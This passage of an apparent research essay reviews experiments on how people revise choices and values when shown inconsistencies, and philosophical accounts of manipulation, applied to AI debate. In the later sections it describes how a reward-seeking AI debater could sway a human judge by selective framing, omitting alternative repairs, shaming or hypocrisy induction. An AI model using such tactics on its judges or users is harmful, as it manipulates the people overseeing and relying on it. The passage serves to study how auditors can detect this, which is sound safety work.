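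The lack of a significant difference is more informative for some of the other four axioms than for others. In the laboratory, people changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the consistency axiom, but there were only seven conflicts with its reverse, too few for a useful comparison. The evidence on independence is much better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run an online experiment on that axiom with 500 people. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts both with independence (471 conflicts) and with its reverse (216 conflicts). These figures give no evidence that people who broke independence felt, as Savage did, that they had made an error.

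Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find some axioms too complicated to apply. Independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all involved lotteries that combine other lotteries, and participants may not have seen why their choices broke the axiom even when the screen explained it. If so, someone who leaves such a conflict unresolved has not necessarily rejected the axiom.

Another result from the online experiment complicates this explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether participants could resist an obvious but wrong answer, and those who did better were less inclined to side with the independence axiom. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Among people with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner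 (after 28 seconds, against 41 for those who dropped the axiom). Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that quick answers can be a sign of strong preferences, but some people may also have accepted the axiom's answer without thinking much about it.

### How often people would have changed anyway

Two choices can conflict just because the person found the options about equally good and would answer differently on another day. Among Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants who selected the consistency axiom, 46% broke it at least once. If an experimenter asks people to choose again, some conflicts will disappear by chance, whether or not anyone has pointed them out.

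One check is to let people revise choices that already agree. Nielsen and Rehbeck left this out to avoid tiring their participants, but *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) included it. In that study, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, with the same decision presented in several forms. For example, students chose between two-stage gambles, and elsewhere between one-stage gambles with the same overall probabilities. About a quarter of those who completed both sessions initially answered these two questions differently.

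The students later saw their answers in pairs. They said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both, and could then change one answer, both or neither. About half of the pairs already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the pairs that conflicted and only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed.

People therefore don't change their answers merely because someone invites them to. But this doesn't quite rule out chance. The pairs that agreed probably included fewer close decisions, and the students could see their earlier answers and leave them alone, so the 1.9% doesn't show how many conflicts would have vanished if the students had answered the questions afresh. Asking whether two answers should match may also have suggested that they should. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any method of this kind puts some pressure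 on people to give the answer the researcher seems to want.

By the end of the second session, inconsistent answers had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%. But even after several rounds of reconsideration, the students' answers were no more consistent with one axiom, which requires people to make the same choice whether or not they are aware of what might have happened earlier. Suppose a 50-year-old has to choose between a safe and a risky investment. Under this axiom, her choice should stay the same if she also sees the investments she could have ended up with had her luck or her earlier decisions been different. The students faced the same kind of prompt throughout, so pressure from the researchers cannot fully explain the changes they made to their other answers.

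### Rules that people never accepted

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment favoured the axioms. Seeing absurd rules alongside the real ones may have made the real ones look better. Nothing in the experiment gave participants a reason to break an axiom, and only people who had selected an axiom had a chance to reconsider it. Herweg and colleagues ran a modified version in Bonn with 237 people, four axioms and no control axioms. They chose lotteries in which someone might break an axiom to avoid regret, such as these three:

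| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

The columns stand for the same random draw, so a person who picks one lottery can see what another would have paid. Someone who hates regret might choose as follows:

- B over A, because it would hurt to get €5 when B would have paid €14.
- C over B, because it would hurt to get €3 when C would have paid €9.
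- A over C, because it would hurt to get €9 when A would have paid €24.

These preferences are circular, but there is a reason for each. The regret depends on what the person turned down, as with Maurice's fear of being a coward. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 100 people the same lotteries in 1991, with the prize amounts halved and in pounds, 21% made exactly these circular choices.

In the Bonn experiment, participants could revise any of their answers, including choices that broke no axiom. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and endorsed it at the end, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and did not endorse it at the end. Of the 240 violations that met either definition, 167 (70%) were intentional and 73 were mistakes.

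This count treats the two groups differently, because a person had to change their choices for a violation to count as a mistake, but could do nothing at all and have it count as intentional. In 71% of the intentional cases, the person had refused the axiom at the start and still refused it at the end. Some of them may have had firm reasons, and others may just have wanted to finish. The proportion of intentional violations was much lower among people who had accepted the axiom at the start:

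| Axiom | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, those who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

Herweg and colleagues regard figures restricted to people who had accepted an axiom as biased. They are right for their purpose, which is to learn whether people accept the axioms, because leaving out everyone who refused an axiom makes it look more popular than it is. Someone who wants to know whether a judge's commitments conflict needs the restricted figures, because breaking a rule one never accepted is not a conflict. On those figures, Herweg and colleagues' results are closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's than the headline figure of 70% suggests. People who had accepted stochastic dominance mostly corrected themselves, while those who had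 accepted transitivity or consistency were almost evenly divided.

The two experiments differ more in how often participants accepted the axioms in the first place. Participants in Bonn selected them 61% of the time on average, and branch independence only 40% of the time, while the overall rate in Ohio was about 85%. The lack of absurd alternatives may explain part of this gap, but Herweg and colleagues also described the rules differently and called them "choice assistants". So a judge's agreement to a general rule may depend on how a debater presents the rule and what else the debater presents with it.

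### Arguing against each person's choice

A debater shows the judge a conflict and also argues for a way to resolve it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried something similar in 1974 by giving 29 people written arguments about their answers to Allais's problems. Few changed their answers, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck. But the sample was small, and the choices were hypothetical.

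Both Bayle et al. and Herweg et al. contrast Nielsen and Rehbeck's results with those of Humphrey and Kruse, who published a larger version of the 1974 experiment in 2024. Their 147 participants chose between lotteries for real money, including a pair of problems like Allais's. Each participant then read one argument against their own choices. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read a defence of Savage's position, and those who had followed it read a defence of Allais's. All of them then made the two choices again.

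| First choices | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke the principle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |
| Followed the principle (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |

Violations therefore went from 60 to 61, or about 41% of participants both times. The arguments did change which kind of violation people committed. In Allais's pattern, a person takes the safer gamble in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. The other kind is the reverse. Before the arguments, the violations were split fairly evenly between the two. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

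Humphrey and Kruse had no group that chose again without reading an argument, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments affected people's choices. Initially, 59% of participants followed the principle. If people's second answers had nothing to do with their first, about 35 of the 60 who broke it would have followed it the second time without reading anything. The actual number was 32. Real choices are not that random, but the figure of 32 alone is not good evidence that Savage's argument persuaded anyone.

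The evidence for the effect of Allais's argument is stronger. In the same extreme case, about 36 of the 87 people who had followed the principle would have broken it the second time, split fairly evenly between the two patterns. In fact, 31 switched to the pattern the argument defended and only 2 to the reverse, a split too lopsided to be due to chance.

Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's only 36%, but this difference also doesn't show that Savage's argument was better. Different people read the two arguments, and those who read Savage's may have been less sure of their choices to begin with. In related work, Kruse gave some people both arguments and others only the one against their choice, and found no difference in how often they switched.

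These results differ from those of neutral confrontation, but the studies also differed in many other ways, so we can't attribute the difference to the arguments alone. For example, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had accepted a general rule before they saw that their choices violated it, whereas Humphrey and Kruse's participants had not accepted any rule and read about the principle only as it applied to the two problems in front of them.

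### What a revision is evidence of

When someone changes a choice after seeing that it conflicts with a rule, they may have corrected a mistake or formed a new preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation of a rule that a person would not stand by if they fully understood the rule and the choices. They regard the revised choice as the better guide to what the person wants, because the person made it with more information.

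This is convincing when the person has overlooked something, such as the fact that two questions were the same, but less so when the person was undecided. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all to match it. This person may not have had a preference that the original choices could misrepresent, and may simply have used the rule to decide.

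As Dietrich and colleagues report it, the economist Itzhak Gilboa's test counts a way of behaving as rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it, so the test doesn't require knowing what they wanted all along. The result can depend on which analysis they see, which gives whoever selects it some control. After reading Allais's argument, 33 of Humphrey and Kruse's participants abandoned choices that followed the sure-thing principle, so by Gilboa's test those choices were irrational for them. If they had read Savage's argument instead, many would presumably have kept those choices, which would then have counted as rational.

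Many economists make the stronger assumption that people who choose inconsistently still have consistent *latent preferences*, which they would reveal if they had full information, attention and self-control. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this idea to defend nudges, policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any options. They say nudges can make people better off "as judged by themselves".

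Sugden, whose doubts about an inner rational agent Irving and Askell take up, has criticised this assumption with several co-authors. In their article on Savage, Dietrich and colleagues give the example of someone with circular preferences. As in the academic's case, the circle doesn't show which preference to correct, so an economist who wants to help would have to find a fault in how the person formed one of them.

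Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's change of mind to see whether he found anything of that kind. Before he looked at the ticket table, he preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Looking only at tickets 1 to 11, he consulted what he called his "purely personal taste" and preferred the $500,000. He was indifferent about the other tickets because they paid the same either way. By the sure-thing principle, he then preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He now had opposite preferences about the same gambles and had to give up the earlier one.

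Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's reasoning was legitimate. It answers Broome's doubt that people can become rational just by learning what rationality requires. Savage reasoned from preferences he found he had when he looked at the table, not from the premise that rationality required him to choose Gamble 3. But he never showed that his first preference had come from faulty thinking, or that he had secretly preferred Gamble 3 from the start. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that his idea of correcting an error makes sense but doesn't support economists who claim to identify errors in other people's choices.

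Benjamin and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman's reply that economists can find it useful to attribute latent preferences to someone without supposing that these exist inside the person. Hausman describes such preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to that person. He adds that talk of latent preferences is problematic if nobody can learn about them from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as a way to do this. They assume that choices people make after more thought are closer to those they would make after unlimited thought, and they acknowledge that this may not always be true.

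This is a good answer to the charge that economists have invented an inner agent, but it depends on people being free to dispute the account they are given. The Cornell students could say that different answers made sense, and for one axiom many of them kept answering differently. Nobody in that experiment gained if a student revised one answer instead of the other, whereas an AI debater gains when the judge affirms the account that helps its side. It could show the judge Savage's table of tickets to get her to choose Gamble 3, or Allais's original problems to get her to choose Gamble 4, and she might sincerely affirm either account.

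## What people change when their moral and political values are shown to conflict

The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach held that people change in only one direction, towards the kind of person they already believe themselves to be. In experiments at Michigan State University from 1966 onwards, he showed students a conflict in their own values, and on average their values were still different more than a year later. If he was right about the direction of change, a debater who can choose which account of a judge's preferences to offer her still cannot freely decide how her values will change.

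### The message about freedom and equality

Other psychologists had mostly created inconsistencies, by getting people to act against their beliefs or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed. Rokeach looked for inconsistencies that people already had without noticing. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes his procedure, known as *self-confrontation*:

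1. Students ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by how important each was to them.
2. They guessed how students at their university would rank the same values on average.
3. They saw the actual order for 298 students, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter commented that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.
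4. They said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it.
5. They saw how students with different answers to that question had ranked the two values.
6. They compared these figures with their own rankings and said which of their rankings they were dissatisfied with.

The figures in step 5 were as follows:

| Position on civil rights | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
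|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had taken part in a demonstration | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

The experimenter suggested that the unsympathetic students might care a great deal about their own freedom and be indifferent to everyone else's.

A student can consistently rank freedom second and equality seventeenth, because he may want freedom for everybody and still think it matters more than equality. The rankings conflict only if ranking equality low means being indifferent to other people's freedom. The experimenter supplied that premise, as the debaters supplied theirs in the dispute over the widower's estate. A student could have rejected it, but the procedure didn't prompt him to.

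### What changed, and for how long

Rokeach's second experiment was the larger one. Students in the control group ranked their values but saw no message. The table shows how many places each value rose on average and how far attitudes to civil rights moved on a separate scale.

| Time since the message | Equality (message / control) | Freedom (message / control) | Support for civil rights (message / control) |
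|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.91 / 0.68 | 1.48 / 0.20 | −0.46 / −0.69 |
| 3–5 months | 2.30 / 0.71 | 1.16 / 0.21 | 2.09 / 0.20 |
| 15–17 months | 2.68 / 0.32 | 1.59 / 0.22 | 2.79 / 0.86 |

After 15–17 months, 176 students who had seen the message and 147 controls ranked the 18 values again. Those who had seen the message had moved equality up about two and a half places more than the controls had. Attitudes to civil rights had not improved after three weeks but had a few months later, which fits Rokeach's view that people's attitudes follow from their values.

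Students who had seen the message were also more likely to act in support of equality, for example by joining the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation. The researchers recorded such behaviour outside the experimental setting and up to 21 months later, so the students were probably not acting to please the experimenter.

An earlier experiment gave weaker results. After three weeks, 178 students who saw the full message ranked equality 1.72 places higher than before, while 47 controls ranked it 0.79 places higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group, who saw a short version without the figures on civil rights, ranked equality 1.47 places higher, but McLellan reports that their attitudes to black people and equal rights did not change significantly.

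Students ranked freedom higher on average after the message, which is odd because it criticised them for caring too much about their own freedom. Anyone who accepted the criticism could have removed the mismatch by ranking freedom lower. The figures for the 298 students may explain the rise. Freedom came first in those figures because it had the best average position, which could happen even if few students ranked it first. In a later group at the same university, its average position was about fifth. A student who had ranked freedom fifth would have seen that his fellow students apparently ranked it first, and he may have moved closer to their ranking. If so, part of the change came from following other people rather than from an inconsistency.

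### The claim that change runs only one way

When two commitments conflict, logic does not determine which one to give up. Most psychological theories of Rokeach's time described a conflict between two beliefs, either of which might change. Rokeach argued that the conflict is always between a person's self-image and their perception of how they are doing. The self-image stays fixed, so whatever makes the person dissatisfied with themselves has to change. On his account, a student who thinks of himself as fair-minded and discovers that he ranks equality seventeenth among his values will rank it higher rather than decide that he is unfair.

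McLellan, who worked with Rokeach, concluded that the experimenter's power over other people's values "is not an arbitrary power". Experimenters can change those values only if they guess correctly how their audience see themselves.

Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, studied students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th among their values. He expected this low ranking to clash with the self-image of one group and fit that of the other. Both groups went through self-confrontation designed to raise their ranking of equality. Five weeks later, the ranking had risen significantly only in the group where he expected a clash.

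This is evidence that the message does not work on everyone who ranks equality low. It is weaker evidence that values change in only one direction, because both groups received a message encouraging them to rank equality higher. A direct test would give some students an equally skilful message encouraging them to rank it lower. McLellan doubted that such a message could succeed because universities at the time encouraged students to value equality. That social pressure is hard to separate from self-image. Rokeach himself wrote that society most influences how people judge their own morality, so a message against equality might fail because it conflicts with the student's self-image or because everyone around him disapproves of it.

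According to McLellan, researchers in this tradition had not yet measured anyone's self-image when he wrote. They assumed that students thought of themselves as democratic and tolerant. A supporter of the theory can therefore explain any failed prediction by saying that the experimenter was wrong about how the students saw themselves.

That is how McLellan explains the result of an experiment at a southern university. Weddell (1971), in *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, tried to make black students more militant. The students saw figures showing that black students who were not committed to helping black people ranked "a world at peace" first and "black value system" fifteenth, while committed students ranked peace sixteenth and "black value system" second. The accompanying comment called the first group extremely unrealistic for putting peace ahead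 of their own people's oppression.

Students who answered immediately afterwards ranked the two values differently from the control group. McLellan reports no difference that the message could explain among those who answered three or six weeks later, and attitudes did not differ at any point. He suggests that the students did not think of themselves as opposed to peace, and that the message asked them to abandon something they valued highly, whereas Rokeach's message let students value equality more without giving up freedom. Whether or not the theory is right, people may accept an accusation of inconsistency more readily when the proposed change requires them to give up little.

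### Inconsistency or a charge of selfishness

If students changed because they had discovered an inconsistency, the same kind of message should work on other topics. In 1970, an experimenter at Michigan State tested this with labour unions. He or she first surveyed 114 students about 16 topics to find one where the real figures would support the message. No topic showed the same pattern as civil rights in how students ranked freedom and equality. But students who opposed unions ranked happiness 4th and equality 13th, while those who supported unions ranked them 5th and 7th. One group of students therefore read that opponents of unions might care about their own happiness and be indifferent to other people's. A second group read the same message about opponents of civil rights, also with happiness in place of freedom.

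| Group | Rise in equality after 2 weeks | Rise in equality after 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights message (52 students) | 1.94 | 2.29 |
| Labour union message (37 students) | −0.27 | 0.62 |
| No message (27 students) | −0.15 | 0.48 |

The civil rights message worked about as well as Rokeach's original, although it never mentioned freedom. The labour union message had no detectable effect. Both messages exposed the same kind of mismatch, so the mismatch alone cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that students took the charge of selfishness seriously when the topic was civil rights but could dismiss it when the topic was unions.

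The small groups and less dramatic union figures weaken the comparison. Opponents of unions ranked equality 13th, while opponents of civil rights ranked it 17th. Some students may have found the union message unconvincing because it had less evidence behind it.

A charge of selfishness isn't always necessary, either. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, found that people who had succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, compared with people who had failed. They adapted Rokeach's method to use this finding in an experiment with 87 overweight adults. Those who went through it lost more weight than those who joined a discussion group or received no treatment. Participants weren't accused of selfishness, but they presumably already wanted to lose weight. In both successful messages, people heard that their values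 stood in the way of something they cared about, either being fair or losing weight.

### Which part of the message matters

McLellan tested which parts of the message were needed to change how students ranked the values. He assigned about 290 students to receive the full message or one of three altered versions, or to be in a control group. Four weeks later, they ranked the values again. The table shows how many places higher each message group ranked the two values than the control group did.

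| Version | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Full message | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Students did not rank their own values during the session | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Students saw the figures but had to interpret them for themselves | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Students heard the interpretation but saw no figures about other students | 0.28 | −0.20 |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and the 0.82 is only marginal evidence of an effect. Students therefore seem to have needed both the figures about their peers and someone to interpret them. Hearing the experimenter's opinion was not enough, since students in the last group were told it plainly and did not follow it when they ranked the values again.

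The 62 students who interpreted the figures for themselves wrote down their interpretations, and only 21 drew the contrast the experimenter would have drawn, between freedom for oneself and freedom for others. Twelve of the 17 who already ranked both values high drew it, compared with one of the 16 who ranked both low. McLellan thinks the students whose values were most open to criticism avoided seeing the problem.

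That may be so, but the figures also have other reasonable readings. McLellan classed "Whites don't care about equality because they already have it" as incorrect, but a student who wrote this had arguably understood the figures better than the experimenter. Some of what McLellan calls defensiveness may have been disagreement with a debatable premise, and the full message left less room for disagreement because it presented only one reading.

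This means that a debater's interpretation of what a judge has said deserves more suspicion than the facts. Two debaters could show her the same accurate record of her statements, and the one with the more hurtful commentary may be the one who changes her mind.

Paris (1980), in *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, compared Rokeach's explanation with the rival explanation that people simply copy groups they identify with. Some participants saw only the value rankings of such a group. Others read that their values conflicted with their self-image, with or without evidence from the group's rankings. A fourth set completed a close copy of Rokeach's procedure. Only participants told of the conflict without that evidence raised their ranking of equality significantly more than the control group did. Seeing the group's rankings alone had no effect, and the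 copy of Rokeach's procedure failed to produce a significant increase.

Paris found no support for the copying explanation, but his result also contradicted McLellan's, whose students did not change unless they saw figures about other people. Each result has a plausible explanation of why the method works, but the two explanations are incompatible. The versions also differed in several ways at once, as McLellan acknowledges of his own, so their labels may not identify which difference mattered. These experiments give little support for expecting a particular wording to change a judge's values reliably.

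Even with McLellan's full message, the successful version, about 41% of the students who had ranked equality tenth or lower left it in place or moved it further down. Students who had told the experimenter that they were dissatisfied with where they had put equality moved it by an average of 4.3 places, up or down, compared with 1.6 for satisfied students. Rokeach's theory predicts this difference, but almost any theory would predict that people who say a ranking is wrong are more likely to change it.

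A single person's ranking is also unstable. In the 1970 experiment, two rankings of the same value made about three weeks apart had an average correlation of 0.64. So an auditor who sees one judge move equality up two places after a debate can't tell whether the debate contributed to the change.

### Moving values in any direction within an hour

The strongest evidence against one-way change came from Britain in 2009. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, used a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that arranges values in a circle, with those that serve similar motives next to each other and those that serve conflicting motives on opposite sides. Concern for others (equality, helpfulness) is opposite self-advancement (success, social power), and openness to change (curiosity, an exciting life) is opposite conservation (tradition, politeness).

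Students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values, four of each kind. Maio and colleagues then showed each student an invented ranking, supposedly by other Cardiff students, with one kind of value in the top four places. The kind differed between groups. The students compared this ranking with their own, read a flattering description of people who hold such values and explained in writing why their peers might hold them. Finally, they ranked 16 new values. The analysis covered 166 students, including a control group who did a memory exercise instead.

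| Kind of value promoted | Change in that kind | Change in the opposite kind |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +2.34 | −2.60 |
| Self-advancement | +2.33 | −2.49 |
| Openness to change | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +2.74 | −2.17 |

The figures are average changes in rank. Maio and colleagues moved students towards wealth and authority as easily as towards honesty and social justice. In each case the opposite values fell and the other two kinds hardly changed. When people rank a fixed list, some values must fall if others rise, but that doesn't explain why the losses were concentrated on the opposite side of the circle. The students also hadn't just copied the list they had seen, because the second ranking used new values.

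A judge who thinks she is giving up only one commitment may be giving up others too. If a debater persuades her to care more about success, she may also come to care less about helping people, which the debate never mentioned.

Maio and colleagues told their students that they differed from their peers, in a message that praised the peers, but did not show them a contradiction. The experiment therefore tested social influence more than inconsistency, and its result is somewhat at odds with Paris's failure to find such influence. The students also did the second ranking in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's values were different the next day. Rokeach could accept all of these results and still argue that only changes that fit a person's self-image will last.

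### The evidence on lasting change

Later research has done little to test that reply. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments based on Schwartz's theory and published between 1998 and 2019. Fourteen tried only to increase concern for others. Only two measured values again after a month or more. In one, 58 Israeli students did a half-hour exercise promoting kindness, which included writing an essay to persuade others of its importance. The effect was still present four weeks later.

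In one of the more recent experiments they describe, Ye and Ng (2019) showed pictures from either Western or Chinese culture to 179 students in China who were familiar with both. Students who saw Western pictures then gave more importance to values such as independence and success, while those who saw Chinese pictures gave more to values such as tradition and the welfare of others. The pictures contained no argument. As in Cardiff, the effect was immediate, and a reminder of one culture may make some of a person's values more prominent without altering them.

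Bardi and Goodwin expect values to change less readily than attitudes, because people regard their values as a central part of who they are. In their model, as Russo and colleagues explain it, a cue such as a picture or a song can briefly shift someone's priorities, but a lasting change usually takes repeated cues or conscious reconsideration. Schwartz told The Psychologist that experiments with such cues are good for demonstrating cause and effect, but he questioned whether they have "any lasting effect".

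The 17-month effect Rokeach found therefore remains exceptional, and it comes from one message about one pair of values at one university during the civil rights era. The effect of a single persuasive text can sometimes last a month. Hollen gave students part of a speech by a well-known psychologist on the importance of "a world of beauty", and McLellan reports that they still valued it more highly a month later. But only a non-random subset of the students answered the second time.

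### What a debater needs

A debater needs the judge's values to change only until she gives her verdict, perhaps minutes after she has read the last argument, because that is when it earns its reward. It could have benefited from the change in the Cardiff students, and in Weddell's students, whose answers looked different immediately afterwards but not three weeks later. If Rokeach was right that people return to values that fit their self-image, that protects the judge in the long run, but it would help her verdict only if she could wait a few weeks before deciding, or decide again.

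A debater can also use Rokeach's rule by choosing which part of the judge's self-image to appeal to. Suppose a city councillor judges a debate about whether to open a homeless shelter in her district. She thinks of herself as compassionate and as someone who keeps her word, and she has promised residents that she will oppose new shelters. Both debaters point to a real conflict and ask her to become more like the person she believes she is. One tells her that a compassionate person would not leave people on the street to protect a promise made for votes. The other tells her that residents trusted her, and that it is easy to be compassionate when they bear the burden.

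Either debater could strengthen its appeal with a related technique called *hypocrisy induction*, in which people first argue for a principle and then recall times they failed to live up to it. Once they have defended the principle aloud, changing their conduct is easier than taking the principle back. If the first debater asks the councillor why compassion matters in politics before mentioning the shelter, she will already have made part of the debater's case herself. The second debater could do the same by asking her about promises. Following either debater would move her towards her self-image, so Rokeach's rule doesn't determine how she will vote, even if it is true.

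## Telling clarification from manipulation

Whether either of the councillor's debaters manipulates her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Suppose the debater in favour of the shelter never says anything false. The councillor has said that she should keep her promise to oppose new shelters, and that she should never leave people on the street if she could house them. The city has no other free beds, so she can't do both. The debater proves this, then argues that she should break the promise because promises have to give way when people may freeze to death.

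She could also repair the inconsistency by deciding that she should house people whenever she can do so without breaking her word. She would then vote against the shelter for now and could ask the residents to release her from the promise. The debater doesn't mention this repair because it would lose her vote.

The main accounts of manipulation give different verdicts on this debater:

| What manipulation is | Does the debater manipulate her? |
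|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses reason | No. She follows an argument and judges it. |
| Trickery | Yes, if it leads her to think that breaking the promise is the only way out. |
| Pressure | No, unless it also makes voting against the shelter costly for her, for example by shaming her. |
| Hidden influence | It depends on whether she could easily notice that a repair is missing. |
| Indifference to whether she sees her reasons | Probably, and it might be so even if the debater had shown her both repairs. |

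### Manipulating someone with good arguments

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the idea that manipulation bypasses reason with subliminal advertising, which is popularly thought to make people want a drink without their thinking about it. The debater doesn't bypass the judge's reason. But neither does someone who uses guilt trips or emotional blackmail, so this definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. A looser definition, which covers any non-rational influence, is too broad. It would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to people, and the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do.

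In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects the whole approach because he thinks people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James exploits no bias and does nothing to stop Jacques thinking clearly.

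Someone might object that James exploited a bad reason, since a meaningless life may still be worth living. Gorin therefore adds a politician who cares only about cutting carbon emissions, which most voters don't want. She adopts the most popular position on everything else, argues for these positions persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulates the people who vote for her because of these policies, even though he stipulates that the policies are right and so give them good reasons to do so.

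Much like the debater, James identifies the one belief whose loss would bring about the result he wants and aims his best arguments at it. Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it justifies anything, so they will use a good reason if it works best. A debater rewarded only for winning has the same incentive.

Gorin's cases have other possible explanations, though. A philosophy lecturer could give Jacques the same arguments without manipulating him, so perhaps James's fault is wanting his cousin dead. The politician may bother us because she conceals her main purpose. The cases do make it hard to maintain that a good argument can never be manipulative, but they are weaker evidence that choosing arguments for their effect is enough to make someone a manipulator. Because James and the lecturer would say the same words, an auditor who reads only the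 transcript of a debate may be unable to tell which of them the debater resembles.

### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996) argued in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when a person dwells on a consideration that matters less to the decision than another. The debater could cause such a failure without lying. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor wants a patient to refuse a treatment that she has insisted on having. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she changes her mind.

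Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle holds that the manipulator must regard the belief or feeling they induce as faulty, while others say it must actually be faulty. Both tests are hard to apply to the debater, because it is unclear whether an AI system regards anything as faulty, and nobody has established which way of resolving the councillor's inconsistency is right. But an auditor can check one belief without settling either issue. If the councillor thinks that breaking the promise is the only way to be consistent, she is wrong, and the auditor can find out whether she thinks so by asking her.

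On a third view, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. The debater has so far put no such pressure on the councillor. It would if it added, "I don't know how you could face the families at the next funeral."

Noggle has since tried to unify trickery and pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 "Mistake Account" treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads people to act against their own better judgment. On this account, the remark about the funeral manipulates the councillor if she votes for the shelter to escape the shame while still thinking she ought to keep her word.

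If the shame changes her mind instead, the verdict depends on whether the shame was appropriate. The encyclopedia entry suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative at all when they plan to do something seriously immoral. So to decide whether the debater may shame her, an auditor would first have to decide how wrong it is to leave people on the street, which is what the debate is about.

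### Hidden influence and indifference to reasons

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. The councillor knows the debater is trying to win her vote, but she doesn't know it has left something out. She could find out by asking, "Is there another way to resolve this?" Whether the influence counts as hidden depends on how likely she is to think of asking.

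Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to the hidden-influence view because people can manipulate each other openly. He borrows the example of someone who wants a promotion and tries to get a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. This person drinks in front of the rival, offers drinks and makes no secret of the plan. Klenk also points out that on the hidden-influence view, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as its target sees through it. The same debate speech would then manipulate an inattentive councillor but not an alert one. He worries that this view shifts responsibility to the victim and encourages governments to educate the public when they should regulate the manipulators.

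Klenk's own definition is that someone manipulates a person if they use some method to try to get that person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons there are for it. They would have used the method even if it had revealed none. This probably describes any debater that has learned only to win, including one that shows the judge every repair because judges happen to reward it. An auditor could test for this indifference by giving the debater two arguments that win equally often, one that explains why lives matter more than promises and one that flatters the councillor. If the debater uses them interchangeably, it fits Klenk's definition.

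Klenk's definition is broad, and he suspects that manipulation in his sense is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children. A debater that leaves out a repair because it failed to think of it doesn't count as manipulative under this definition, although the councillor is no better informed than if the omission had been deliberate. A designer who used only this definition would learn something about the debater's training but little about whether the judge understood her choice.

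### Accounts written for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They had recommender systems and chatbots in mind, but all four features are also relevant to the debater.

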